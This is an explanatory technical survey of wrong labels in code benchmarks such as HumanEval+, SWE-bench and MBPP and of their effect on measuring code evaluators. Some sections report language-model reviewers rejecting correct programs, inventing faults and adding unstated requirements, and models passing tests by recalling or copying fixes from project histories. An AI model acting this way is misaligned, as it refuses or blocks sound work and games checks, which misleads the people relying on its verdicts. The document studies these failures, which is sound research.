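HumanEval+, an enlarged version of HumanEval, has an average of 764 tests per problem. Liu and colleagues built it in 2023 with a tool called EvalPlus. They first gave ChatGPT each reference solution with some existing tests and asked for inputs that might expose bugs, which produced about 30 inputs per problem. Their program then made 1,000 more by changing these slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or deleting part of a string. For 83 of the 164 problems, the team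 also wrote rules to exclude invalid inputs, such as a negative number where the problem requires a positive one. They got the expected outputs by running reference solutions that they had rewritten and checked themselves.

Pass rates fell for nearly all of the 26 models tested. GPT-4's fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models overtook ChatGPT. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, which had been level with it, was now slightly ahead at 64.6%, and Phind-CodeLlama went from two points behind to almost four ahead. So the false passes had affected the models' ranking as well as their scores.

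Liu and colleagues also found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten were logic errors like the one in the date checker, five were unhandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were the slow solutions.

These models are old, but the drops in their scores still matter for checking evaluators, because many published comparisons used labels from HumanEval's original tests or translations of those tests.

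### Coverage and mutation scores

No test suite can check everything, so researchers use coverage and mutation scores to judge whether a suite is good enough. Coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. A mutation score is the share of planted bugs that the tests detect. To compute it, a tool makes many copies of the reference solution, each with one small change such as "<" replaced by "<=", and counts how many of these mutants fail at least one test.

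Low coverage means the tests never ran some of the code, but high coverage is weak evidence that the code is correct. ChatGPT's faulty program for finding shared elements has no branches, so a single test covers it completely, including the line with the bug.

A mutation score is more demanding, because the tests have to notice a change in the output. But it has gaps too. Here is a correct program for finding the largest number in a list:

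```python
def largest(numbers):
    biggest = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > biggest:
            biggest = n
    return biggest
```

Suppose the suite has two tests, whose inputs are the lists [1, 3, 2] and [5]. Together they run every line and make the comparison come out both true and false. They also detect the obvious small changes, such as replacing ">" with "<" or starting from the second number instead of the first. No test can detect replacing ">" with ">=", because that change never affects the result. Programmers call such a changed copy an equivalent mutant.

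The program that starts from 0 passes both tests, even though it fails on lists of negative numbers. A mutation tool introduces small errors into a correct program, while a model may misunderstand the problem or choose a different method with its own special cases. A high mutation score is therefore evidence that a suite detects small errors, but not that it covers the mistakes models make.

Liu and colleagues measured this gap while trying to shrink HumanEval+. They kept the original tests and added just enough new ones to match the full suite on a measure such as branch coverage or the number of mutants detected. They also tried keeping the tests needed to catch every wrong program written by other models.

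| Suite | Tests per problem | GPT-4 pass rate | ChatGPT pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Same branch coverage as the full suite | 11 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Same mutants detected | 11 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Same wrong programs from other models caught | 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| All three combined | 16 | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

The full suite, with 764 tests per problem, lowered GPT-4's pass rate by 12.2 points. A smaller suite with the same branch coverage lowered it by only 2.4 points, and one that detected the same mutants lowered it by 5.5. Choosing tests that had caught other models' mistakes worked far better, producing most of the full suite's drop with only 14 tests per problem. This makes sense if models tend to make the same mistakes.

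CodeAssay shows how far coverage and mutation scores can diverge. Its tests execute 98.5% of the statements and 97.0% of the branches in the reference solutions but detect only 82.6% of 4,008 mutants. The hidden tests, which decide the grades, detect 74.8%. Siddeeq and colleagues didn't identify equivalent mutants, so the true mutation scores are higher by an unknown amount.

It takes careful reading to tell whether a mutant that passes the tests is still correct or has a bug the tests miss. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports this difficulty on a small scale. When the researchers reversed operators in HumanEval's reference solutions, five altered solutions still passed. Some were still correct, but the others were wrong and passed because the tests were too weak.

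### Errors that cancel in the average

Adding tests, as Liu and colleagues did, mainly turns passes into fails. Siddeeq and colleagues looked for errors in both directions. For each CodeAssay task, an author who hadn't written the task looked for faults in the reference solution, searched for behaviour that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and tried to write wrong programs that would pass.

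The team kept detailed records for the first 138 tasks, and 87 of those tasks had at least one defect. In 59 tasks, the reviewer produced a wrong program that passed the tests. In 28, the tests required something the description didn't state, and in seven, the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. The team dropped three tasks and repaired the rest, which raised the number of assertions in the 135 remaining tasks from 814 to 1,242.

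Seven models had each answered the 135 tasks under two prompts, and the resulting 1,890 programs were graded with both the old and the repaired test suites. The repairs changed the labels of 170 programs, or 9.0%. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

A stable average pass rate is not evidence that the labels are right. The average barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%, because the changes nearly cancelled out. But under the standard prompt, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

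The count of 87 may overstate how often the old tests failed correct programs. The models worked from the repaired descriptions and saw the repaired public tests, so some of their programs may have followed instructions that the old suite didn't reflect. Given the old descriptions, the models might have written different programs. The split between false passes and false fails is therefore less certain than the finding that about one label in eleven changed.

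### Accepted solutions on a contest site

Programming contests usually have stronger tests than benchmarks like HumanEval, because experts write them and contestants' rankings depend on them. Xie and colleagues audited 20,375 human-written C++ solutions, covering 106 problems, that the Japanese contest site AtCoder had accepted.

The auditor was a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. It built its own test suite from each problem's description and one accepted solution, without seeing the official tests or the solutions under audit. For each input, Xie and colleagues took the answer that eight accepted solutions agreed on as the right one. A separate program, written by a language model from the description alone, checked that every input was legal, since a correct program may crash on an input that the problem rules out.

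The agent's tests initially flagged 746 solutions that the official suite hadn't caught as wrong. Xie and colleagues then removed:

- 10 that the official tests caught as too slow
- 7 whose failures they couldn't reproduce
- 125 where a larger vote among accepted solutions supported the flagged program
- 15 that differed only in the rounding of decimal numbers

That left 589 solutions, or 2.9% of those audited, spread over 74 problems. With four more agents, the total rose to 906, or 4.4%.

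The audit's main weakness is that it takes the right answers from accepted solutions, whose correctness it puts in doubt. The 125 withdrawn flags show that eight accepted solutions can agree on a wrong answer, although 123 of these flags came from a single problem. To guard against this, Xie and colleagues had a model write new solutions without seeing the disputed answers. The new solutions supported all 589 findings. People also reviewed 203 findings from the five agents and overturned none, which puts the likely error rate below about 2%.

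Across the five agents, the check for legal inputs excluded 1,094 solutions that had failed only on illegal inputs. Counting them would have more than doubled the total of 906.

The official tests were still better overall. They caught 1,136 solutions that AtCoder had rejected and Codex's tests missed. An automatically generated suite can therefore find many of another suite's false passes and still label programs less accurately overall.

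### Tests from real software projects

SWE-bench sets larger tasks, each taken from a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to write a patch, a set of changes to the project's code, and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Because those tests were written for one particular change rather than for any valid solution, they are likely to reject some correct patches and accept some incorrect ones. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the tasks, which led to a 500-task subset called SWE-bench Verified.

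*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a different subset of 300 tasks. If a model's patch and the developers' patch gave different results, two of the authors read both and decided whether the original tests had been too weak. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests in Lite, and 92 of 584 in Verified.

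One of these tasks involved fitting a curve to pairs of x and y values, some of them missing. The original test had missing values in both x and y. A model's patch passed this test but stopped with an error when only x had missing values.

Yu and colleagues also found wrong labels in cases where the tests themselves were fine. SWE-bench uses a script to extract test results from a text log, and the script sometimes treated a comment as a test name. A corrected script exposed 64 false passes in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. Together, the new tests and the corrected script identified 345 wrong patches.

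Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that three coding tools had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the patches broke something that had worked before. These are the least disputable false passes in any of the SWE-bench audits, because the patches fail the developers' own tests.

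They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that one of two patches passes and the other fails. It found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the developers' patches, but a difference isn't necessarily an error. One author inspected 77 of these patches, discussing unclear cases with a second, and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't judge the other 51 because the problem reports didn't specify what the program should do.

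Wang and colleagues estimate from this that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, counting every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from vague descriptions, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

Both of these audits covered only patches that had passed, so they couldn't find correct patches that failed. OpenAI looked for those in February 2026. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, like the function name in the Pylint example. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came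 from a change that fixed three faults.

The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a model often failed them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI didn't review the other 362 tasks. OpenAI has an interest in the result, because flawed tasks make its models' remaining failures look less like the models' fault. But the published examples are easy to check and support OpenAI's conclusion.

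A model can pass a flawed test if it remembers the original fix. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's history that such a parameter existed. Its patch may well be correct and deserve to pass, but another correct patch without that parameter fails. The two patches then get different labels because only one reflects knowledge of the project's history.

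OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

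The reviewers disagreed most about tests that let incomplete patches pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of all the tasks, which estimated that 15–24% were unsolvable. That is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

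Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for a different reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Copying makes the benchmark a poor measure of those models, but a copied solution that works is still correctly marked as a pass.

### Writing new tests for each patch

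Yao and colleagues argue that no fixed suite can cover every way models will go wrong, so their system, TestJack, writes new tests for each passing patch. An agent running GPT-5.5 splits the task description into separate requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A test counts against the patch only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then checks whether the description requires the tested behaviour, and it may not infer requirements from the reference solution.

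They applied this to 4,487 passing patches by recent models on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing patches | Judged wrong | Share | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
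| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All five | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the patches judged wrong. Its developers had written their tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of SWE-bench. The high rate may partly reflect longer tasks with more requirements, since a patch that misses any one of them is wrong. Because Yao and colleagues audited only passing patches, their audit could only lower success rates. A similar search for correct patches that failed the tests would have raised some of those rates.

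TestJack's evidence is stronger than a model's opinion because anyone can rerun the test that a patch failed. The test proves that the patch and the reference behave differently, but the difference is a fault only if the patch violates what the description requires. TestJack uses a language model to make that judgment, which Wang and colleagues couldn't make for 51 of their 77 patches.

Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the answer isn't very stable. They also tried a reduced version of the audit on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, which audits a few patches per task and reuses the resulting tests on all the others. It rejected 1,863 patches, compared with 1,265 in the full audit, and the full audit had rejected only 49% of those 1,863. Yao and colleagues mainly blame vague task descriptions. One DeepSWE task, for example, requires a program to write its output to a file named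 by the user, but the description doesn't make clear what should happen if the name contains a colon. The reference handles this case and many patches don't. The full audit is meant to treat such cases as faults in the description, while the reduced version can count them against every patch.

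## How wrong labels change an evaluator's measured quality

When a test label is wrong, an evaluator loses credit for judging the program correctly. If the label errors are unrelated to the evaluator's scores, a short formula gives the size of the loss. But if the tests and the evaluator miss the same bugs, the evaluator's measured quality can be too high, and a worse evaluator can rank above a better one.

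### The formula for unrelated errors

Let a be the share of passing labels that are wrong, b the share of failing labels that are wrong, and D the evaluator's true Somers' D. Suppose we pick one program with a passing label and one with a failing label at random.

| Which labels are right | Chance | What the pair really compares | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1 − a)(1 − b) | Correct against incorrect | D |
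| Only the failing label | a(1 − b) | Two incorrect programs | 0 |
| Only the passing label | (1 − a)b | Two correct programs | 0 |
| Neither | ab | Incorrect against correct | −D |

The zeros depend on an assumption: once we know whether a program is really correct, a wrong label says nothing more about its score. An incorrect program that slipped past the tests then scores like any other incorrect program. Adding up the rows gives

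measured Somers' D = D × [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] = D × (1 − a − b)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) studied how to train models on unreliable labels. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, they prove the equivalent result for the AUC, which becomes (1 − a − b) × AUC + (a + b)/2. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) derive it again under the same assumption, as a special case of a more general theorem in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*.

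Suppose the tests in the running example still pass 20 programs and fail 80, but four labels of each kind are wrong. Then 20 programs are actually correct, 16 with passing labels and four with failing ones. A flawless yes/no evaluator accepts exactly those 20, so it agrees with the labels on 16 passing and 76 failing programs and disagrees on four of each. Evaluator B has the same four counts, so the flawless evaluator's phi is also 0.75. This equals 1 − 0.20 − 0.05, where 0.20 and 0.05 are the shares of passing and failing labels that are wrong.

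B made eight mistakes and was measured against perfect labels, whereas this evaluator made no mistakes but was measured against labels of which eight were wrong. Any coefficient computed from the counts is therefore the same for both. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, makes the same point in its guidance on comparing a new test with an imperfect one. If the two tests agree poorly, statistics alone can't show which is wrong. If B were measured against the faulty labels, its own errors would add to the errors in the labels, and its phi would average 0.56.

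Unrelated errors leave the ranking of evaluators intact on average, because every evaluator's Somers' D shrinks by the same factor. The same is true of tau-b and Spearman's coefficient when the evaluators score the same programs. But a ranking by percentage of correct verdicts can change. Suppose one evaluator accepts all 20 correct programs and 8 of the 80 incorrect ones, and another accepts only 10 correct programs and no incorrect ones. The first has the higher true accuracy, 92% to 90%, but against the faulty labels the second scores higher on average, 86.0% to 84.8%.

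The gaps between evaluators also shrink. A difference of 0.10 in Somers' D becomes 0.075, so a researcher would need nearly 1.8 times as many problems to detect it as reliably.

### The same tests can do more damage on another benchmark

The values of a and b depend on the programs as well as the tests. In the example, the tests pass 5% of incorrect programs and fail 20% of correct ones. Menon and colleagues show how to convert such rates into a and b for any mix of programs:

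| Programs that are really correct | Wrong passing labels (a) | Wrong failing labels (b) | Flawless evaluator's measured Somers' D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 65% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 6% | 17% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 54% | 1% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 86% | 0.2% | 0.14 |

When almost every program is incorrect, a few false passes can outnumber the real passes. The same can happen with false fails when almost every program is correct. Somers' D doesn't depend on the pass rate if the labels are perfect, but it does if they are imperfect. An evaluator could therefore look worse on a hard benchmark like APPS than on HumanEval even if neither the evaluator nor the tests were any worse on APPS.

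For a real benchmark, we can estimate a, the share of passing programs that are actually wrong, from the enlarged HumanEval suites that Liu and colleagues built. These rejected about 14% of the GPT-4 programs that had passed the original tests. If the label errors were unrelated to the evaluator's score, a flawless evaluator checked against the original labels would have a Somers' D of at most 0.86.

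### Bugs that the tests and the evaluator both miss

The assumption of unrelated errors is doubtful for code. A program that passes a test suite despite a bug usually works on ordinary inputs, so it looks more like a correct program than most incorrect ones do. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies the harder case where the chance of a wrong label depends on the item.

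Suppose 20 of 100 programs pass the tests, but four of those have a subtle bug. The 80 failing labels are all right. Two evaluators differ only in how they treat the subtle bugs:

| Evaluator | Accepts, of 16 correct | Accepts, of 4 with subtle bugs | Accepts, of 80 other incorrect | Measured Somers' D | True Somers' D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses subtle bugs | 15 | 4 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Catches subtle bugs | 15 | 0 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

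The better evaluator appears far worse. The formula predicts that both values will fall by a fifth, to 0.67 and 0.71. The value for the evaluator that catches subtle bugs falls by about that much. The evaluator that misses them has four of its mistakes counted as correct, so its measured value is higher than its true one.

How much an evaluator's mistakes overlap with the wrong labels can matter more than how many of each there are. In the earlier example, eight labels are wrong, four of each kind. An evaluator that also makes eight mistakes, four of each kind, has a true phi of 0.75. Its phi against the labels is 1 if its mistakes fall on the same eight programs as the wrong labels, and 0.50 if they all fall on different ones.

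An evaluator can also learn label errors during training. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven multiple-choice and preference benchmarks and looked for questions where stronger models were more likely to reject the official answer. One reward model (a model trained to score answers) agreed with 78% of the official answers flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect it had trained on overlapping data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Code evaluators trained and tested on labels from the same benchmark, such as MATCH, run the same risk.

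### Do language models reject correct code?

The clearest example of label errors changing a result comes from research on whether language models are too strict. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models correct programs and asked whether each met its requirement. The models usually rejected more programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval solutions when asked only for a verdict and 11.0% with the longer prompt. But the experiment used only correct programs, so it can't show whether the longer prompt also helps models catch more bugs.

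Their next study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), paired each correct program with a buggy version, giving 164 pairs from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP and 40 from QuixBugs, a collection of short algorithms with known defects. Five models judged the programs under three prompts, which asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a fix. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on MBPP rose from 35.9% with the shortest prompt to 87.9% with the longest.

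Jin and Chen also classified the reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In 14.1%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the description. They concluded that models tend to invent faults, though they acknowledged that the reference solutions and tests might not match the written requirements. If a program labeled correct actually has a logic error, the label is wrong, and the model's correct rejection is counted as a false one.

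### Farrag's replication

In November 2026, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM 5.3 Flash. The models judged the same Python programs under the same three prompts, along with Java translations of the HumanEval programs. Farrag also audited the labels.

The audit found that the MBPP tests had never run. Their structure was like this, with an invented assertion:

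```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(3) == 9
```

The code defines `check` but never calls it, so any function that loads without an error passes. All 533 reference programs had passed this way, and so had 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 reference programs passed and no buggy ones did. The labels came from knowing which version contained the planted bug, not from the test runs, but the missing call had hidden errors in them.

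The errors counted more because of repetition. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 tasks, and eight reference programs that failed stronger tests appeared 46 times. Of the 528 distinct buggy versions, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts told models to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them were identical to an apparently correct program. A model that followed the prompt and accepted one of these 28 was marked as wrongly accepting a buggy program.

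Farrag checked every program against the strongest public tests for its task and removed programs whose labels were contradicted or could not be checked. The remaining "audited" set had 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. Farrag then looked for inputs that made the 424 programs fail, and found defects in 79 of them.

One of the faulty MBPP programs should return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. The task's example is also wrong, giving 4 for an input of 5. The program had passed the audit because the available tests didn't expose the fault.

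For the "adjudicated" labels, Farrag removed the defective programs and restored a few that the audit had wrongly excluded. These are the results under each kind of scoring, going from the verdict-only prompt to the explain-and-fix prompt. The averages for the original study are Farrag's, and Somers' D is calculated from the two error rates.

| Models and scoring | False rejection | False acceptance | Somers' D |
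|---|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original scoring | 41.9% → 60.7% | 11.5% → 7.9% | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| New six models, original scoring | 14.9% → 20.3% | 6.8% → 5.6% | 0.78 → 0.74 |
| New six models, audited labels | 10.6% → 16.0% | 1.0% → 0.8% | 0.88 → 0.83 |
| New six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% → 5.9% | 1.0% → 0.8% | 0.95 → 0.93 |

Label errors can't explain the large difference between the top two rows, which use the same programs and scoring. The models, their settings and the date all changed between those rows. The move to the audited labels also involved adding the Java programs, averaging the results differently and reading the models' verdicts more strictly. The fall from 16.0% to 5.9% is the best evidence of the effect wrong labels can have, because it comes from the same models' answers with a corrected set of programs.

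Farrag found the defect in 39 of the 79 defective programs by systematically examining the programs that models had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt. In 29 of those 39, a model that rejected the program had already named the defect. These correct diagnoses had counted as mistakes under the audited labels.

Some of the defects are debatable. In 22 of the 39 programs, the only fault appears at a numeric limit, for example when a Java integer becomes too large to store. If we count all programs with only such faults as correct, the adjudicated false-rejection rates become 5.0% and 8.7%.

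The models still rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. The increase was 5.4 percentage points on the audited labels (95% interval 4.0 to 6.7) and 2.2 points on the adjudicated ones (1.1 to 3.2). But the longer prompt also produced useful fixes and explanations. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two strongest test suites. According to other models acting as judges, 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. When a model tried to fix a correct program, the fix failed the tests or didn't run 28.9% of the time, after excluding the defective programs.

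Farrag also tried showing the models what a program returned on the examples in its description. This reduced false rejections by 1.5 points on the audited labels, but by only 0.4 on the adjudicated ones, too little to distinguish from zero. Letting a model run code didn't obviously help either. In a separate trial, a coding agent using GPT-6.2 Astra rejected 18.2% of the audited correct HumanEval programs and accepted none of the buggy ones. In 168 of the 171 sessions where it issued commands, it ran only its own rewrite of the program, which couldn't show whether the original had a fault.

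### When a flawless evaluator looks worse than average

The tests had wrongly passed 79 defective programs. A flawless evaluator would have rejected all of them, so its false-rejection rate on the audited labels would have been 18.6%. The six models averaged a lower rate, 10.6%, with the verdict-only prompt because they accepted many of these defective programs.

GLM 5.3 Flash had the lowest rate, 1.9%, or about eight rejections. Even if all eight were justified, it accepted at least 71 of the 79 defective programs. GPT-6 Luna had the highest rate, 24.8%, or about 105 rejections. At least 26 of the programs it rejected had no confirmed defect, so GPT-6 Luna was probably too strict, but GLM's rate was lower partly because it missed bugs.

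Jin and Chen's remedy for false rejections also depends on good labels and tests. When a model rejects a program and offers a fix, their filter runs both versions. It overturns the rejection if the two versions behave alike, or if the original passes and the fix fails. In their experiments, this reduced the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%.

Farrag applied the filter to 195 rejections of audited "correct" Python programs, and it overturned 62. In 82 of the rejections it upheld, the program and the fix gave different outputs on a newly generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases, and supported the fix's output in 57 and the "correct" program's output in two. Many of the supposed false rejections had therefore led to working counterexamples against the labels.

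### Re-checking only the disagreements

Re-checking only the programs on which the tests and the evaluator disagree saves effort but favours the evaluator. Medical researchers call this method discrepant resolution. It can turn disagreements into agreements, but it misses the programs that the tests and the evaluator both judged wrongly.

Suppose the tests pass 500 of 1,000 programs and fail 500, with 50 wrong labels in each group. An evaluator that guesses at random agrees with the tests on about 500 programs. About 50 of the disagreements involve a wrong label, and correcting only those labels raises the evaluator's apparent accuracy to about 55%. The other 50 or so wrong labels are among the agreements, where the evaluator gets credit for matching them. Correcting those too would return its accuracy to about 50%.

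The FDA advises against using the corrected results to estimate accuracy. It says a trustworthy re-check of the disagreements can show whether the new or the old test is right more often, but not by how much. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles on evaluating medical tests without a perfect reference, also reports that researchers generally advise against the practice because its estimates are biased.

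The usual fix is to re-check a random sample of the agreements as well. If the tests and the evaluator disagree on 80 programs and agree on 920, a researcher could check all 80 disagreements and 92 of the agreements, counting each error found among the 92 ten times. Even if those 92 had no errors, there could plausibly be about 30 among the 920.

Farrag's adjudication is partly exposed to this bias. The systematic search covered the 135 "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt, and a further check covered 27 rejected only under other prompts. Most of the roughly 260 programs that every model accepted were not checked as thoroughly. Farrag acknowledges this limitation and uses the audited labels for the main results.

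If 50 of the accepted programs had undiscovered defects, the false-rejection rate would rise only from 5.9% to about 6.9%, because there would be fewer correct programs to divide by. The true rate is therefore probably much closer to 5.9% than to 16.0%. The false-acceptance rate would change far more, from 0.8% to about 8%, if those 50 programs were counted as buggy.

The adjudicated results also leave out the 79 programs already known to be defective, so accepting them doesn't lower the models' scores. Six models gave 474 verdicts on these programs under the explain-and-fix prompt, and Farrag's counts imply that about 285 were rejections. The models therefore missed about 40% of these accidental bugs, compared with only 0.8% of the bugs in the set labelled buggy. The true miss rate for accidental bugs is probably higher than 40%, because the search for them mostly covered programs that some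 model had already rejected.

With the verdict-only prompt, the evaluator catches about 41% by a similar calculation. If we count the 79 programs as buggy instead of dropping them, Somers' D is about 0.89 under both prompts. The explain-and-fix prompt's apparent disadvantage disappears because its extra false rejections come with more real bugs caught. The selective search affects this comparison less than it affects the error rates, because a defective program accepted under both prompts counts against both.

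### Stronger tests and statistical corrections

Stronger test suites reduce the number of false passes, but the remaining errors may be harder to handle. These suites catch the bugs that well-chosen inputs expose but miss subtle ones, which an evaluator is also more likely to miss. For MBPP, Farrag found a usable enlarged suite for only 31 of the 91 tasks, and in at least one case the suite's reference solution had the same defect as the program being checked.

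Researchers who know a and b can instead correct the measured Somers' D by dividing it by 1 − a − b. Menon and colleagues also give formulas for recovering an evaluator's two error rates. In the running example, the faulty labels would make evaluator B appear to reject 35% of correct programs and accept 8.75% of incorrect ones. The formulas recover its true rates of 20% and 5%.

This correction works only if the tests' errors are unrelated to the models' errors. For the evaluator that misses subtle bugs, dividing 0.90 by 0.80 gives a Somers' D of 1.125, above the maximum possible value of 1. With Farrag's audited labels, 79 of 424 "correct" labels are wrong, so the verdict-only prompt's measured value of 0.884 becomes about 1.09, which is also impossible. A corrected value above 1 is a warning that the tests and the models miss the same bugs, but a value below 1 doesn't show that their errors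 are unrelated.

When the rate of wrong labels is unknown, researchers can try to estimate it by comparing several imperfect methods, such as a test suite and two language-model judges. Latent class analysis treats the truth as unknown and estimates each method's error rates from how often the methods agree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues and the FDA both warn that different assumptions about shared errors can fit the data equally well but give different estimates. Two judges that make the same mistakes could make a correct test suite look wrong. Researchers can also combine several methods into one reference, but they must exclude the evaluator being checked, because otherwise its verdicts would influence the labels it is scored against.

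Label errors also spread to later work that relies on the evaluator. Suppose a researcher uses an evaluator to estimate how many of a model's programs are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends adjusting for the evaluator's mistakes with a formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it as

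estimated share correct = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of correct programs that the evaluator accepts, and q₀ is the share of incorrect programs that it rejects. The denominator is the evaluator's Somers' D.

Researchers have to estimate q₁ and q₀ from labelled programs. Measured against the faulty labels, the flawless evaluator seems to have a q₁ of 0.80 and a q₀ of 0.95. If it then correctly accepts 50% of another model's programs, the adjustment wrongly raises that figure to 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a weak evaluator can greatly amplify such errors. The variance of the estimate also grows as the adjustment's denominator shrinks, so it is nine times as large for an evaluator with a Somers' D of 0.25 as for one with 0.75.

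## What tests leave out, and human ratings as a reference

Most benchmark tests only check that a program returns the right outputs, so a program can be correctly labelled as passing and still be insecure, slow, hard to read or unfit to merge into a project. An evaluator that marks it down for one of these faults will agree less with the tests, although neither the evaluator nor the label is wrong. Some researchers therefore compare evaluators with people's ratings of the code. But people often disagree, and the choice of reference can change which evaluator looks best.

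### Working code with other faults

The clearest figures are for security because researchers can test it separately. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The task descriptions cover only what the software should do, and separate hidden tests check whether it works and whether a known attack succeeds. Six AI coding agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security tests on only 25.1%.

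In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports uploaded files written in YAML, a text format for data. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. It used the YAML library's default loader, which creates any object specified in the file, so an attacker could exploit it by uploading a malicious file. Two other models used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

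Given these results, checking an evaluator that also judges security against functional labels could badly understate its accuracy. GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked on about 89% of the tasks and was both working and secure on 24.7%. An evaluator that accepted exactly the working and secure programs would therefore accept 28% of the programs with a passing functional label and none of the others. Its Somers' D against the functional labels would be 0.28, even though it judged every program correctly by its own criterion.

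Ordinary code is probably safer than this, because Wu and colleagues chose tasks with known vulnerabilities and favoured hard ones. But *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports a similar problem on a different benchmark, with exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote. When one sentence asking for secure code was added to the task, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%.

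Tests can miss slow code even when the purpose of a change is to make it faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes by coding agents and found that, for most of them, the accompanying tests also pass on the old, slow code. Such tests can show that a fix broke nothing, but not that it made the program faster.

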